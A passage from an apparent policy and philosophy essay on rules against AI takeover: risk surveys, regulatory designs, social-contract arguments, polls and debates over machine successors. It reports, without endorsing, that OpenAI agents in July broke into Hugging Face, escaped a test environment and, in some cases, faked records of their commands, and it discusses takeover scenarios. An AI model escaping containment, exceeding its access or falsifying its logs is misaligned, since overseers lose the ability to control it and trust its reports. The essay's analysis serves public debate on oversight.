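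The answers also predate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and opinion may have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the earlier AI Impacts survey, 34% wanted slower progress and 34% wanted faster progress.

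More recent forecasts are about other disasters. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. A takeover that killed nobody would not count. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, but a loss of $100 billion, less than Hurricane Katrina cost, was enough to qualify as a catastrophe.

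### Whether the numbers have any basis

Geoffrey Hinton recently called a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". But International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him saying "nobody knows how to estimate it". Sceptics think the second remark makes the first worthless.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when catastrophe would become unavoidable. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, and that regulators should look at how companies and governments use AI now. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some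 researchers* that a scientific claim has to be one that evidence could refute.

The surveys contain evidence for the sceptics too. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but gave the same chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but occupations consist of tasks, and 56 years is a very large gap. In another group's experiment, people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower than people usually give. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other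 researchers.

The sceptics are right that these numbers are not measurements, and no legislature should write 10% into a statute as if it were one. But a bad estimate can be too low as easily as too high. People can also test for some of the steps towards a takeover, even if they can't test the final probability. For example, they can check whether agents break out of a test environment and hide what they did. OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs in July, and some of them faked records of their commands. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, so their review could not include such evidence.

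AI Impacts also argues that guessing is unavoidable. A government that lets a project go ahead has also guessed at its risk, even if it never wrote down a number. The practical question is how to design a rule that works with guesses this poor.

### A fixed probability

Nuclear regulators use numerical limits. In the United States, they aim for no more than one case of serious core damage in every 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers estimate the risk by listing the ways pumps, valves and power supplies could fail, taking the failure rates from past records, and multiplying the probabilities along each chain of events. Regulators can also compare the estimate with experience. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had major meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years,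 which is worse than the American goal.

A takeover rule could set a limit in the same way, say one in a million for each large training run. The company would probably estimate the risk and a regulator would check the estimate. But there are no failure rates for takeovers to base it on, and people might not be able to collect any after the first takeover.

The company could get its risk estimate under the limit by leaving out a chain of events that would raise it. In 2008 the owner of the Fukushima plant calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but it kept defences designed for about 6. With AI, leaving something out would be even easier, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model could gain control.

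A very low limit also demands more certainty than anyone has. Suppose a regulator believes that a training run is almost certainly harmless, but thinks there is a probability q that the pessimists are right and the risk is 10%. Even if the run is perfectly safe otherwise, it meets a limit of one in a million only if

q × 0.1 ≤ 0.000001

so q can be at most one in 100,000. Hardly anyone could honestly be that sure about the most powerful models. The same sum would let a campaigner, or a rival company, block a harmless project by publishing a frightening estimate. The regulator would have to ask for evidence before giving an estimate any weight at all, and would then be judging arguments more than calculating probabilities.

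### Proof of safety by the developer

A rule can instead put the burden of proof on the developer, as the October 2025 statement on superintelligence does. In some industries the developer has to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil installations after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

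Under this standard the developer estimates the risk and the regulator decides whether to believe the estimate. This suits AI, where companies know far more about their systems than officials do. The standard can also appeal to people who do not believe in AI takeover. A computing veteran writing in the magazine Persuasion dismisses the idea that machines will form their own goals and turn on humanity, but still wants independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems under government standards.

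A safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an inquiry found that the people who compiled it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An AI company could make the same assumption about its own system, and it could also control what outsiders see, as OpenAI did in METR's review of the July attack.

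Even when the burden of proof is on the developer, the law has to say how much doubt is acceptable, because nobody can prove that a complicated machine is safe in the way that a mathematician proves a theorem. The October 2025 statement calls for "broad scientific consensus". That could mean that nine in ten AI researchers put the risk at 1% or less, but the AI Impacts survey suggests that only about a quarter do now.

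### A ban on a whole class of systems

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons altogether, so governments don't have to calculate the danger of each germ. A takeover rule could ban superintelligence, or long-term planning agents, in the same way. Legislators would estimate the risk once, when deciding that the whole class was too dangerous, and an inspector would only have to decide whether a system belonged to that class.

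Anyone who wants to get round the rule will therefore mainly target the definition. For example, a company could sell a long-range planner as an office assistant. People could also exploit exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work on germs for peaceful purposes, and after ratifying it the Soviet Union ran an enormous weapons programme behind a civilian organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. A class ban would also stop some safe systems, and their developers would have no way to show that they were safe.

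A ban with exemptions would deal with that last problem. The dangerous class would be illegal by default, and a developer could earn an exemption with a safety case. Any numerical limit would apply to the total risk from all exemptions, as a check on the regulator. Doubt would count against the developer, because a regulator can reverse a mistaken refusal the following year but may never get the chance to reverse a mistaken approval. Refusals also do harm, for example by delaying medicines, but a company's guess would no longer be enough to impose the risk on people who never agreed to it.

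The regulator should also choose the examiners and publish every result, including the failures. If a company could try ten examiners, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous system, it would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one who passed it.

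## Justifying the rule to the people it binds

A company that trains a dangerous model puts people at risk without their consent. The takeover rule also burdens people who never agreed to it. A researcher might have to abandon a project, and a patient might have to wait longer for a medicine. If lack of consent is an objection to what the company does, it is also an objection to the rule, unless supporters can give each of these people a good reason to accept it. The main contract theories differ on what counts as a good reason.

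### Hobbes and Gauthier: a bargain for safety

Thomas Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* (1651) in exile during the English Civil War, argued that people without a government would live in constant fear, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by a trick or with the help of friends. Everyone therefore has a reason to give up the freedom to attack others if the others do the same. Applied to AI takeover, the argument runs:

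1. People accept limits on what they may do because the limits make them safer.
2. The limits make them safer only while nobody is strong enough to ignore them.
3. An AI that had taken over would be strong enough to ignore them.
4. So people who want to keep this protection have reason to forbid one another to run too high a risk of creating such an AI.

Hobbes held something close to the second premise. He wrote that a man with irresistible power would not have needed a contract and could have ruled everyone as he saw fit. He thought God ruled on this basis.

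However, Hobbes's remedy for fear was a sovereign with almost unlimited power, but that sovereign is powerful only because his subjects obey him, fight for him and pay taxes. They also stop owing him obedience once he can no longer protect them. An AI with robot soldiers would lose nothing if its subjects stopped obeying it. This is a reason not to read Hobbes as recommending a machine ruler, even though he called the state an "artificial man".

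The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier rebuilt the argument with game theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to race or hold back. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so two companies that only maximise their own payoff will both race. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become the sort of agent who keeps agreements with others who are likely to keep them. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back has an average payoff of 3p, which is better than the 1 each gets when both race as long as p is above one third. This argument gives no company a reason to stop alone, so supporters of the rule also have to give each company some assurance that the others will hold back.

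In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, applies similar reasoning to states. He argues that the countries leading an arms race could lose control of their own military systems, and that "no nation has an interest in this outcome." This shows that every country loses if they all race, but each might still prefer to race while the others stop. His better evidence is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's nations have ratified, although governments probably found those weapons easier to give up because they were not very useful in battle.

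The main weakness of this approach is that it protects only those who have something to bargain with. Gauthier accepted that animals fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. If a superintelligence came to need humans as little as humans need pigeons, humans would fall outside it too. That is a reason to want the rule. But a poor country with no AI industry has little to bargain with even now. Under this approach, the powerful states could agree on a takeover rule among themselves, on terms that suited them, and owe that country nothing.

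### Rawls: choosing without knowing one's place

John Rawls removed bargaining power from the contract. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. He argued that under certain conditions they would use maximin, which means comparing the worst outcome of each option and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A Rawlsian argument for the takeover rule would be:

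1. A rule is fair if people would choose it without knowing their own place in society.
2. They would choose by maximin if they had no reliable probabilities, cared little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could face an intolerable outcome under the other options.
3. All of this is true of the choice about AI takeover.
4. The worst outcome without the rule is worse than the worst outcome with it.
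5. So they would choose the rule.

The probabilities are unreliable, since AI researchers disagree widely about them. It is also fair to call a takeover intolerable if it kills everyone or leaves them powerless for good.

But many people would care a lot about the gains. A healthy Dane with a good salary could live well without superintelligence. Someone with pancreatic cancer or a farmer who can't feed her children has much more to gain from it, and behind the veil anyone might turn out to be either of them. Rawls assumed that the cautious option would guarantee everyone a satisfactory minimum. The takeover rule does not do this by itself, so a Rawlsian would have to combine it with other measures, such as giving poor countries cheap access to the medicines that safer AI helps to discover.

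The fourth premise is also open to doubt. Under the rule, some people will still die young of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, so the worst position may be an early death with or without the rule. A Rawlsian can break that tie by comparing the next-worst positions, since a lethal takeover kills everyone while most people survive under the rule. The possibility of a pandemic that only a superintelligence could stop is harder to answer, because such a pandemic might be as bad as a takeover. It is less likely, though, if the rule leaves more limited medical AI legal.

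The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd in general. He pointed out that it would require a New Yorker with a dull job to refuse a much better one in Chicago, because the plane might crash on the way. Rawls replied that maximin was only for special conditions, which air travel doesn't meet because airlines have excellent statistics. AI development comes much closer to meeting them. But maximin ignores probabilities, so it would forbid a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of takeover as firmly as one with a 10% chance. A Rawlsian can use it to argue for having a takeover rule, but not to decide how much risk the rule should allow.

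### Scanlon: a rule nobody can reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) has no veil. People know who they are, and a rule stands if none of them could reasonably reject it. Each person may object only on his or her own behalf, and nobody may add up the complaints of different people. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Scanlon's theory requires saving Ann, however many people have headaches. The argument for the takeover rule becomes:

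1. A rule is justified if nobody could reasonably reject it, given the alternatives.
2. People could reasonably reject a general permission to risk AI takeover, because it might cost them their lives or their control over them.
3. The complaints against the takeover rule are weaker than this, or legislators can meet them by changing the rule's details.
4. So the takeover rule is justified and the general permission is not.

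Under the ban on adding up different people's complaints, supporters of the rule can't object to a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone by citing 8,200 expected deaths. Each person can complain only of their own one-in-a-million chance of dying, which is roughly the average American's chance of dying on the roads over three days. Contractualists disagree about how much weight such a complaint should get.

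### Judging the risk or the harm

Some contractualists judge complaints ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone acts, while others judge them ex post, by what people actually suffer. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante view with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. A safe vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. A risky vaccine would independently give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

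About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the risky vaccine, while the safe one will leave every child with a paralysed leg. Judged ex post, a dead child has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so the doctors should use the safe vaccine. But Rüger considers the choice from the position of one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to her and the safe one only 8. The same is true for every other child. A doctor who chose the risky vaccine could tell each family, including the bereaved, that it was the best choice for their child when she made it. Rüger reports that Scanlon first held the ex post view but later changed his mind and credited Frick.

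Rüger himself rejects the ex ante view. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of reinforced glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, which kills the hostage inside, or at the reinforced ones, which leaves 25 people disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's life has an expected value of 10 × 25/26, or about 9.62, if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. So on the ex ante view, you should let him kill someone. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make a difference, and he argues that Frick has brought back the adding up of small harms that contractualism was meant to exclude.

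This dispute affects whether a risky AI project may go ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a 5% chance of causing a takeover that kills everyone. It would also raise a dying patient's chance of survival from zero to 30%, and better medicine would raise a healthy person's chance by one percentage point. Before the project starts, the healthy person's chance of survival falls by four points on balance, while the patient's rises by 30. On the ex ante view, the patient has the strongest claim, so the project may go ahead however many healthy people it endangers. If there are about 8.2 billion of them, the expected net loss among them is roughly 330 million lives.

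On the ex post view, we compare the patient's death if the project is stopped with everyone's death if there is a takeover. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally serious complaints, so this view favours the rule. But the comparison counts the takeover deaths in full even though they will probably never happen. With the risky vaccine, the doctors can be practically certain that some child will die. With a takeover risk like this one, either everyone dies or nobody does, so a 5% risk to each person is also only a 5% chance that anyone dies. If the ex post view counts in full only the harms that somebody is sure to suffer, it may favour the patient too.

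Scanlon's test, however, applies to general principles, not to individual projects. A law that let one company run a 5% risk would let other companies do the same. After fifty such independent projects, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 92%. A healthy person would then have a much stronger complaint than the patient, whether judged ex ante or ex post, so both camps have reason to accept a limit on the total risk. Applying the ex ante view to each project separately would be a serious mistake, because it could approve all fifty.

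James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a wider dilemma. If actual harms count in full, contractualists can hardly justify most public policy, since even building a bridge may kill a worker. If only expectations count, as on the ex ante view, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Compensation partly resolves this dilemma. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* treats compensation as part of what often justifies everyday risky practices, and argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims should receive it. After an AI takeover there might be no court to award compensation and nobody left to receive it, so a takeover risk is harder to justify than an equal risk of dying in traffic.

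### What a contractualist can object to in extinction

Supporters of the rule often mention the enormous number of people who would never live if humanity died out. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), argues that a contractualist cannot use this reason. She considers four things that might make extinction wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
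- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause living people pain or death.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

A contractualist counts only the pain, deaths and trauma against human extinction, because these happen to people who can object to them. People who never exist have no complaint, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a harm to anyone in particular. If everybody freely decided not to have children and the last generation died content, a contractualist would have little objection.

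The 8.2 billion people alive today can already object to being killed, so the takeover rule doesn't need merely possible people to have a claim to exist, though some philosophers reply that contractualism could give them one. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that people in the far future have only extremely weak claims to assistance on both the ex ante and the ex post view. A supporter who wants to appeal to trillions of future lives therefore needs a different moral theory.

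A takeover need not kill anyone. An AI might keep people healthy and entertained but never again let them decide anything important. Finneron-Burns's four reasons are about extinction, so they don't settle this case, but a contractualist can still object to it. Most people want a say in where they live, what work they do and who governs them, and each of them could complain on their own behalf about permanently losing that say.

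### Four people who might reject the rule

A dying patient has the strongest complaint, because she might die if the rule slows AI down, though people dispute how many lives faster AI would save. She could reasonably reject a rule that banned a drug-discovery program with no real chance of taking over, but it is harder for her to reject a ban on systems that endanger everyone. Many countries let terminally ill patients try unproven drugs, but those patients risk only their own lives. She would be asking billions of other people to risk theirs, and most people think killing is harder to justify than failing to save. Her best argument is for exempting a single project whose developers can show that it is very safe.

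The government of a poor country could say that rich countries grew rich on dangerous technology and now want to stop anyone else from catching up. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 drew the same complaint, because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred the other members from having them. India refused to sign and tested a nuclear device in 1974. But an AI takeover would harm the poor country as much as the rich ones, and the poor country currently has no say over the companies that might cause one. It can reasonably reject a rule that lets the current leaders in AI keep their most dangerous systems or gives them all the benefits of the permitted ones, but it has much less reason to reject a rule that applies equally to everyone and shares those benefits.

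A researcher might lose a career he had trained for and the freedom to pursue a question that fascinates him. These are real losses, but he could work on something else, and scientists already accept limits. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The experiments resumed under safety guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in California the next year. The researcher would have stronger grounds to object if the law were carelessly drafted. He could reasonably reject a law that threatened him with life imprisonment for work he had no way of knowing was forbidden, or one that banned ideas for more efficient training when a narrower ban would do.

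An advocate of machine successors may think the universe would contain more knowledge or happiness with machines in charge. That reason is impersonal, and Scanlon's test excludes impersonal reasons, so she cannot use it to reject the rule. For the same reason, a supporter cannot defend the rule by saying that human civilisation is precious in itself. The advocate of machine successors could object personally that the rule frustrates her life's work, but that work would take away everyone else's control over their lives. This does not prove her wrong about what would be best, because Scanlon's theory covers what people owe to one another, which may not be all that matters.

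### What voters say

Pollsters have also surveyed real people. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported on a Data for Progress poll about the Sanders–Casar bill. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, described a poll by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". The AI Policy Institute published its own survey in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), as did the Future of Life Institute in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

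| Pollster and date | Sample (all in the US) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI for now and permanently ban superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or have no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
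| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same voters | Should companies wait to build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Pause advanced AI development at once until it is proven safe? | Just under two thirds support |

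Support depends heavily on the alternative the poll offers. In AI Policy Institute polling, support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was safety standards rather than no regulation. Support for banning local data centres similarly fell from 57% to 38%. So the 68% for the Sanders–Casar bill may largely reflect dislike of doing nothing, and that question also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The 82% is probably too high as well, because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement and this one mentioned no drawbacks. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a prohibition, which is a reason to look closely at its wording.

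Other surveys have found similar views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% of respondents to a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only 30% of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be developed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Voters seem to want proof of control before AI development goes further, which is closer to a ban with exemptions than to a permanent ban.

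A contractualist, however, has to justify the rule to the 25% who oppose the bill as well as the 68% who support it, since a majority can vote for things that are unfair to the rest. The poll respondents also gave up nothing by answering, and they all live in a country with about 4% of the world's population. Likewise, if 60% of Americans wanted to build superintelligence, that would not entitle them to risk the lives of the other 40%, let alone those of Kenyans. The polls do show that worry about AI takeover extends beyond a few researchers, and they give legislators some reason to think that voters would support a rule.

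### Hume's objection

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought the social contract was a fiction. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748) he argued that almost every government had begun in conquest or usurpation, and that hardly anyone had ever agreed to be governed. Some philosophers said that people consented by staying in the country. Hume answered that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice about staying. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying aboard doesn't mean the man accepts the captain's authority.

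He also argued that even a real contract would not explain why people should obey the law. People should keep their promises because society could not function otherwise, but that is already a reason to obey the law, with or without a promise. Likewise, if the takeover rule protects people from disaster, its supporters can give that as their reason and leave out the imaginary agreement.

Rawls and Scanlon can reply that they never claimed anyone had signed anything. They use an imagined agreement to test whether a rule is fair to each person, much as a parent might ask one child to cut the cake and let the other choose a slice. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rightly observed that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, so it cannot bind anyone the way a signature does. But it can still show that a rule treats someone unfairly. Hume's argument from the needs of society might justify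 the takeover rule without addressing the poor country's complaint, which the contractualist has to answer.

Hume's example of the sleeping passenger also provides a good argument against the AI companies. People who dislike the risk of a takeover cannot leave Earth to escape it, so their staying does not count as consent.

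## Arguing that the future should stay in human hands

An advocate of machine successors can accept everything contractualists say about what people owe one another and still think the universe would be better off with machines in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says such ideas have gradually gained momentum. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) rejects them but acknowledges their appeal, because once AI is smarter and more capable than people, standing in its way can look parochial and selfish.

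Supporters of the takeover rule can answer with "better us than them", but the slogan covers four arguments with different premises. They appeal to loyalty to our own kind, to what machines might fail to value, to the rights of living people, and to the fact that nobody could undo a takeover. Four imaginary cases help to show how far each argument goes:

- Paperclip machines, which feel nothing, kill everyone and turn the Earth into paperclips. (Writers on AI often use paperclips as an example of a pointless goal.)
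- Pattern-makers, which are conscious but have alien aims, kill everyone and then happily arrange asteroids into patterns that no human would find interesting.
- Kind machines, which have better morals than humans, take control without asking. They kill nobody, and they end war and famine.
- Humanity freely votes to put machines in charge for good.

### Loyalty to our own kind

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. The quarrel apparently ended their friendship. Scott Alexander quotes a report of it in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024).

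The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. *Science and Speciesism* quotes Singer's definition of it as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Singer thinks comparable interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species. On his view, favouring someone because she is human is the same kind of mistake as favouring someone because he is white.

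The English philosopher Bernard Williams replied to Singer in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). Applied to AI takeover, his argument is roughly this:

1. The universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it.
2. Things can still be important to someone, and human beings are important to us.
3. We already treat the fact that someone is human as a reason to help, and this loyalty to our species is a respectable ethical attitude.
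4. So we may side with humanity against beings that want to replace or remake it.

When people hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send help without asking how intelligent they are. Williams thinks this response need only mean that humans matter more to other humans, and that critics misread it as a claim that humans matter more in some absolute sense.

A racist could say something similar about white people. Williams answers that racists seldom treated skin colour as a sufficient reason. When challenged, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false. People who rescue a stranger because she is human don't rely on such a false theory. Williams admits, though, that this difference doesn't prove the rescuers are free of prejudice. A critic could say their prejudice is so deep that they have never had to invent an excuse for it.

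Williams's better reply is to Singer's alternative, which is to judge each creature by qualities such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those qualities should count. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, since we also value that. If they count because the universe is better for containing them, then Singer is relying on the cosmic point of view that Williams rejects.

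The philosopher Ned Hettinger disagrees in his teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*. He says that ethics can start from the badness of suffering without imagining that the universe cares about it. He also asks which group loyalties are acceptable, since people have been loyal to their race and their sex as well as to their species. Williams does not answer this well. He shows that Singer's values have no cosmic support either, but one value can be better than another even if neither has that support. Anyone who has burned a hand on a stove has a reason to think pain is bad, and it is harder to find an equally convincing reason for species loyalty.

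In Williams's main example, benevolent and reasonable aliens visit Earth. They are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our customs. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, and suspects that utilitarians, who want the best overall balance of happiness over suffering, will collaborate. The resisters would appeal to "loyalty to, or identity with, one's species". He thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

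Singer replied that he would be on "the side that does what is right". Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes this reply and contrasts it with the view of the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who allows humans to resist out of self-interest. Grau complains that Savulescu's answer changes the subject, because it leaves morality on the aliens' side. Grau defends Williams, but he prefers Singer's candour to Savulescu's answer.

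Singer is right that loyalty cannot excuse everything, but Williams doesn't need it to. Most people think a father may save his own daughter from a fire before two strangers, but not that he may burn down a neighbour's house to keep her warm. Loyalty to humanity could likewise permit people to resist the benevolent machines without permitting them to enslave every machine that has feelings. Williams says that anyone who met such aliens and asked only how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. The aliens could also ask how they should treat us, and so could a conscious AI.

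Williams also attacks the idea that morality should follow an ideal observer, an imaginary being who takes in all the suffering in the world equally. He thinks that anyone who did this, even for a few seconds, would want to destroy the planet to end the suffering. Singer objects that a sensible observer would notice happiness too. Grau answers with a scene from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Ivan's brother says he would not torture one child to death to make everyone happy. But refusing to create a world on those terms is different from killing everyone in a world that already exists, as Grau partly admits, and Singer's argument is stronger. Still, the exchange shows why "better morals" is a dangerous phrase, because if an engineer built a machine to minimise suffering and forgot about happiness, it might kill everyone for ethical reasons.

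It's also unclear whether loyalty to humans has to exclude machines. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of all people are made of silicon instead of carbon, says we would hardly care, and concludes that species is morally arbitrary. Grau replies that the loyalty is to an everyday idea of humanity, not to chromosomes, so the silicon people would still belong. That is a good defence of Williams, but it makes his argument less useful against AI, because a machine that had lived among people for long enough might belong too. *Eigenism* (2026) accepts something like this. It bases partiality on shared history, projects and relationships, so the kind machines are strangers today but might not be in two hundred years. It would deny AI systems much autonomy until society has assimilated them.

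The bigger problem for the takeover rule is that loyalty to humanity gives people a reason to resist AI takeover only if they feel it. It gives an engineer who feels no special attachment to humanity no reason to stop work, so a rule that binds him needs another justification.

### What machines might fail to value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers one in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that a future not shaped by values inherited in detail from humans would contain "almost nothing of worth". His reasoning has four steps:

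1. What humans value has many separate parts.
2. Losing just one of them could make the future nearly worthless.
3. Those parts come from accidents of human evolution, so most possible minds would lack some of them.
4. Human descendants are therefore much likelier than machines to make a future worth having.

Yudkowsky's first example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the wish for variety might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of making discoveries or helping friends without caring whether it ever did either. A third might make real discoveries but not be conscious, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't quite know whether that last mind is possible.

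Boredom helped our ancestors to survive, but Yudkowsky thinks a successful mind could get the practical benefit without the feeling. For example, a diner who only wanted the best meal might try twenty restaurants and then eat the same dish in the best one every night for the rest of his life. He would have explored as much as he needed to and would not be missing anything he cared about.

Yudkowsky also responds to people who think it bigoted to want human values to survive. He would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he could never understand. But he argues that wanting a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and a paperclip-making AI wouldn't share it. Giving up human values in the hope of something wonderfully alien could therefore lead to a galaxy full of paperclips instead.

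The second step is the weakest. A LessWrong post, *On the fragility of values*, agrees that leaving something out can be disastrous but argues that values are robust once somebody has fully specified them. Suppose the worth U of a future equals the lowest of its scores for happiness, freedom, friendship and so on. If a machine ignores freedom, it may let the score for freedom fall to zero, and then U is zero too. Now suppose the machine has the right U but also a pointless extra goal W, such as a liking for paperclips, which can never be worth more than 1 or less than 0. Let b be the best future by human standards and a the one the machine picks. Since it picks a,

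U(a) + W(a) ≥ U(b) + W(b)

and because W(a) can exceed W(b) by at most 1,

U(a) ≥ U(b) − 1

If the best future is worth 1,000, the machine's choice is worth at least 999. So some mistakes ruin everything and others hardly matter. A comment under the post adds that things can be plentiful even if nobody aims at them. For instance, the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it.

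AI has also developed differently from what many people expected in 2009. Engineers train models on an enormous amount of human writing instead of listing values by hand, which could leave out one such as boredom. The models can discuss boredom at length. This makes Yudkowsky's examples less likely, but a model that can discuss a value may still not act on it. For example, only some of OpenAI's agents objected to the July break-in.

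Human descendants may not keep our values either. A Roman senator would probably be appalled by a society with no slaves and no gladiators, and people in the year 4000 may differ from us just as much. If even small differences in values would ruin the future, we would have to fear our own great-grandchildren. The argument therefore works only if our values are easily lost in machines but reliably passed on between humans. That is plausible, because children inherit brains much like their parents' and grow up among people, but it supports a weaker conclusion than that machines would leave "almost nothing of worth".

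Alexander treats this as a set of open questions about the machines. In his optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art and remember humans fondly. In his pessimistic one, a paperclip-making machine destroys even the records of human history because it can use their atoms. He expects something in between and asks about four things.

- Consciousness may come with any sufficiently intelligent information processing, or only with a few kinds. If it is rare, machines could replace us and leave nobody to experience anything.
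- Individuality matters to him because he would sooner accept many distinct successors than one. Companies already run millions of copies of a model, but a society of copies might be more like a hive than a nation.
- Art, philosophy and curiosity may not survive. A paperclip machine would study physics because physics is useful, but it would have no use for music, which may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work.
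- Some people hope that humans and AI will merge, which would settle the question of who succeeds whom. Alexander doubts it. Surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants one. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone. Now the human adds nothing.

Consciousness is the hardest of these to check. Scientists have no agreed test for it, and a model trained on human writing will describe feelings whether or not it has any. A company could therefore replace humanity with unconscious machines while believing they were conscious and happy.

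But a machine might pass every test on the list. If it were conscious, individual, creative and kinder than people, the argument from value would favour it. Robin Hanson and Eric Dietrich, who defend machine successors, can therefore accept much of Yudkowsky's reasoning and still want a different future.

### The right to refuse

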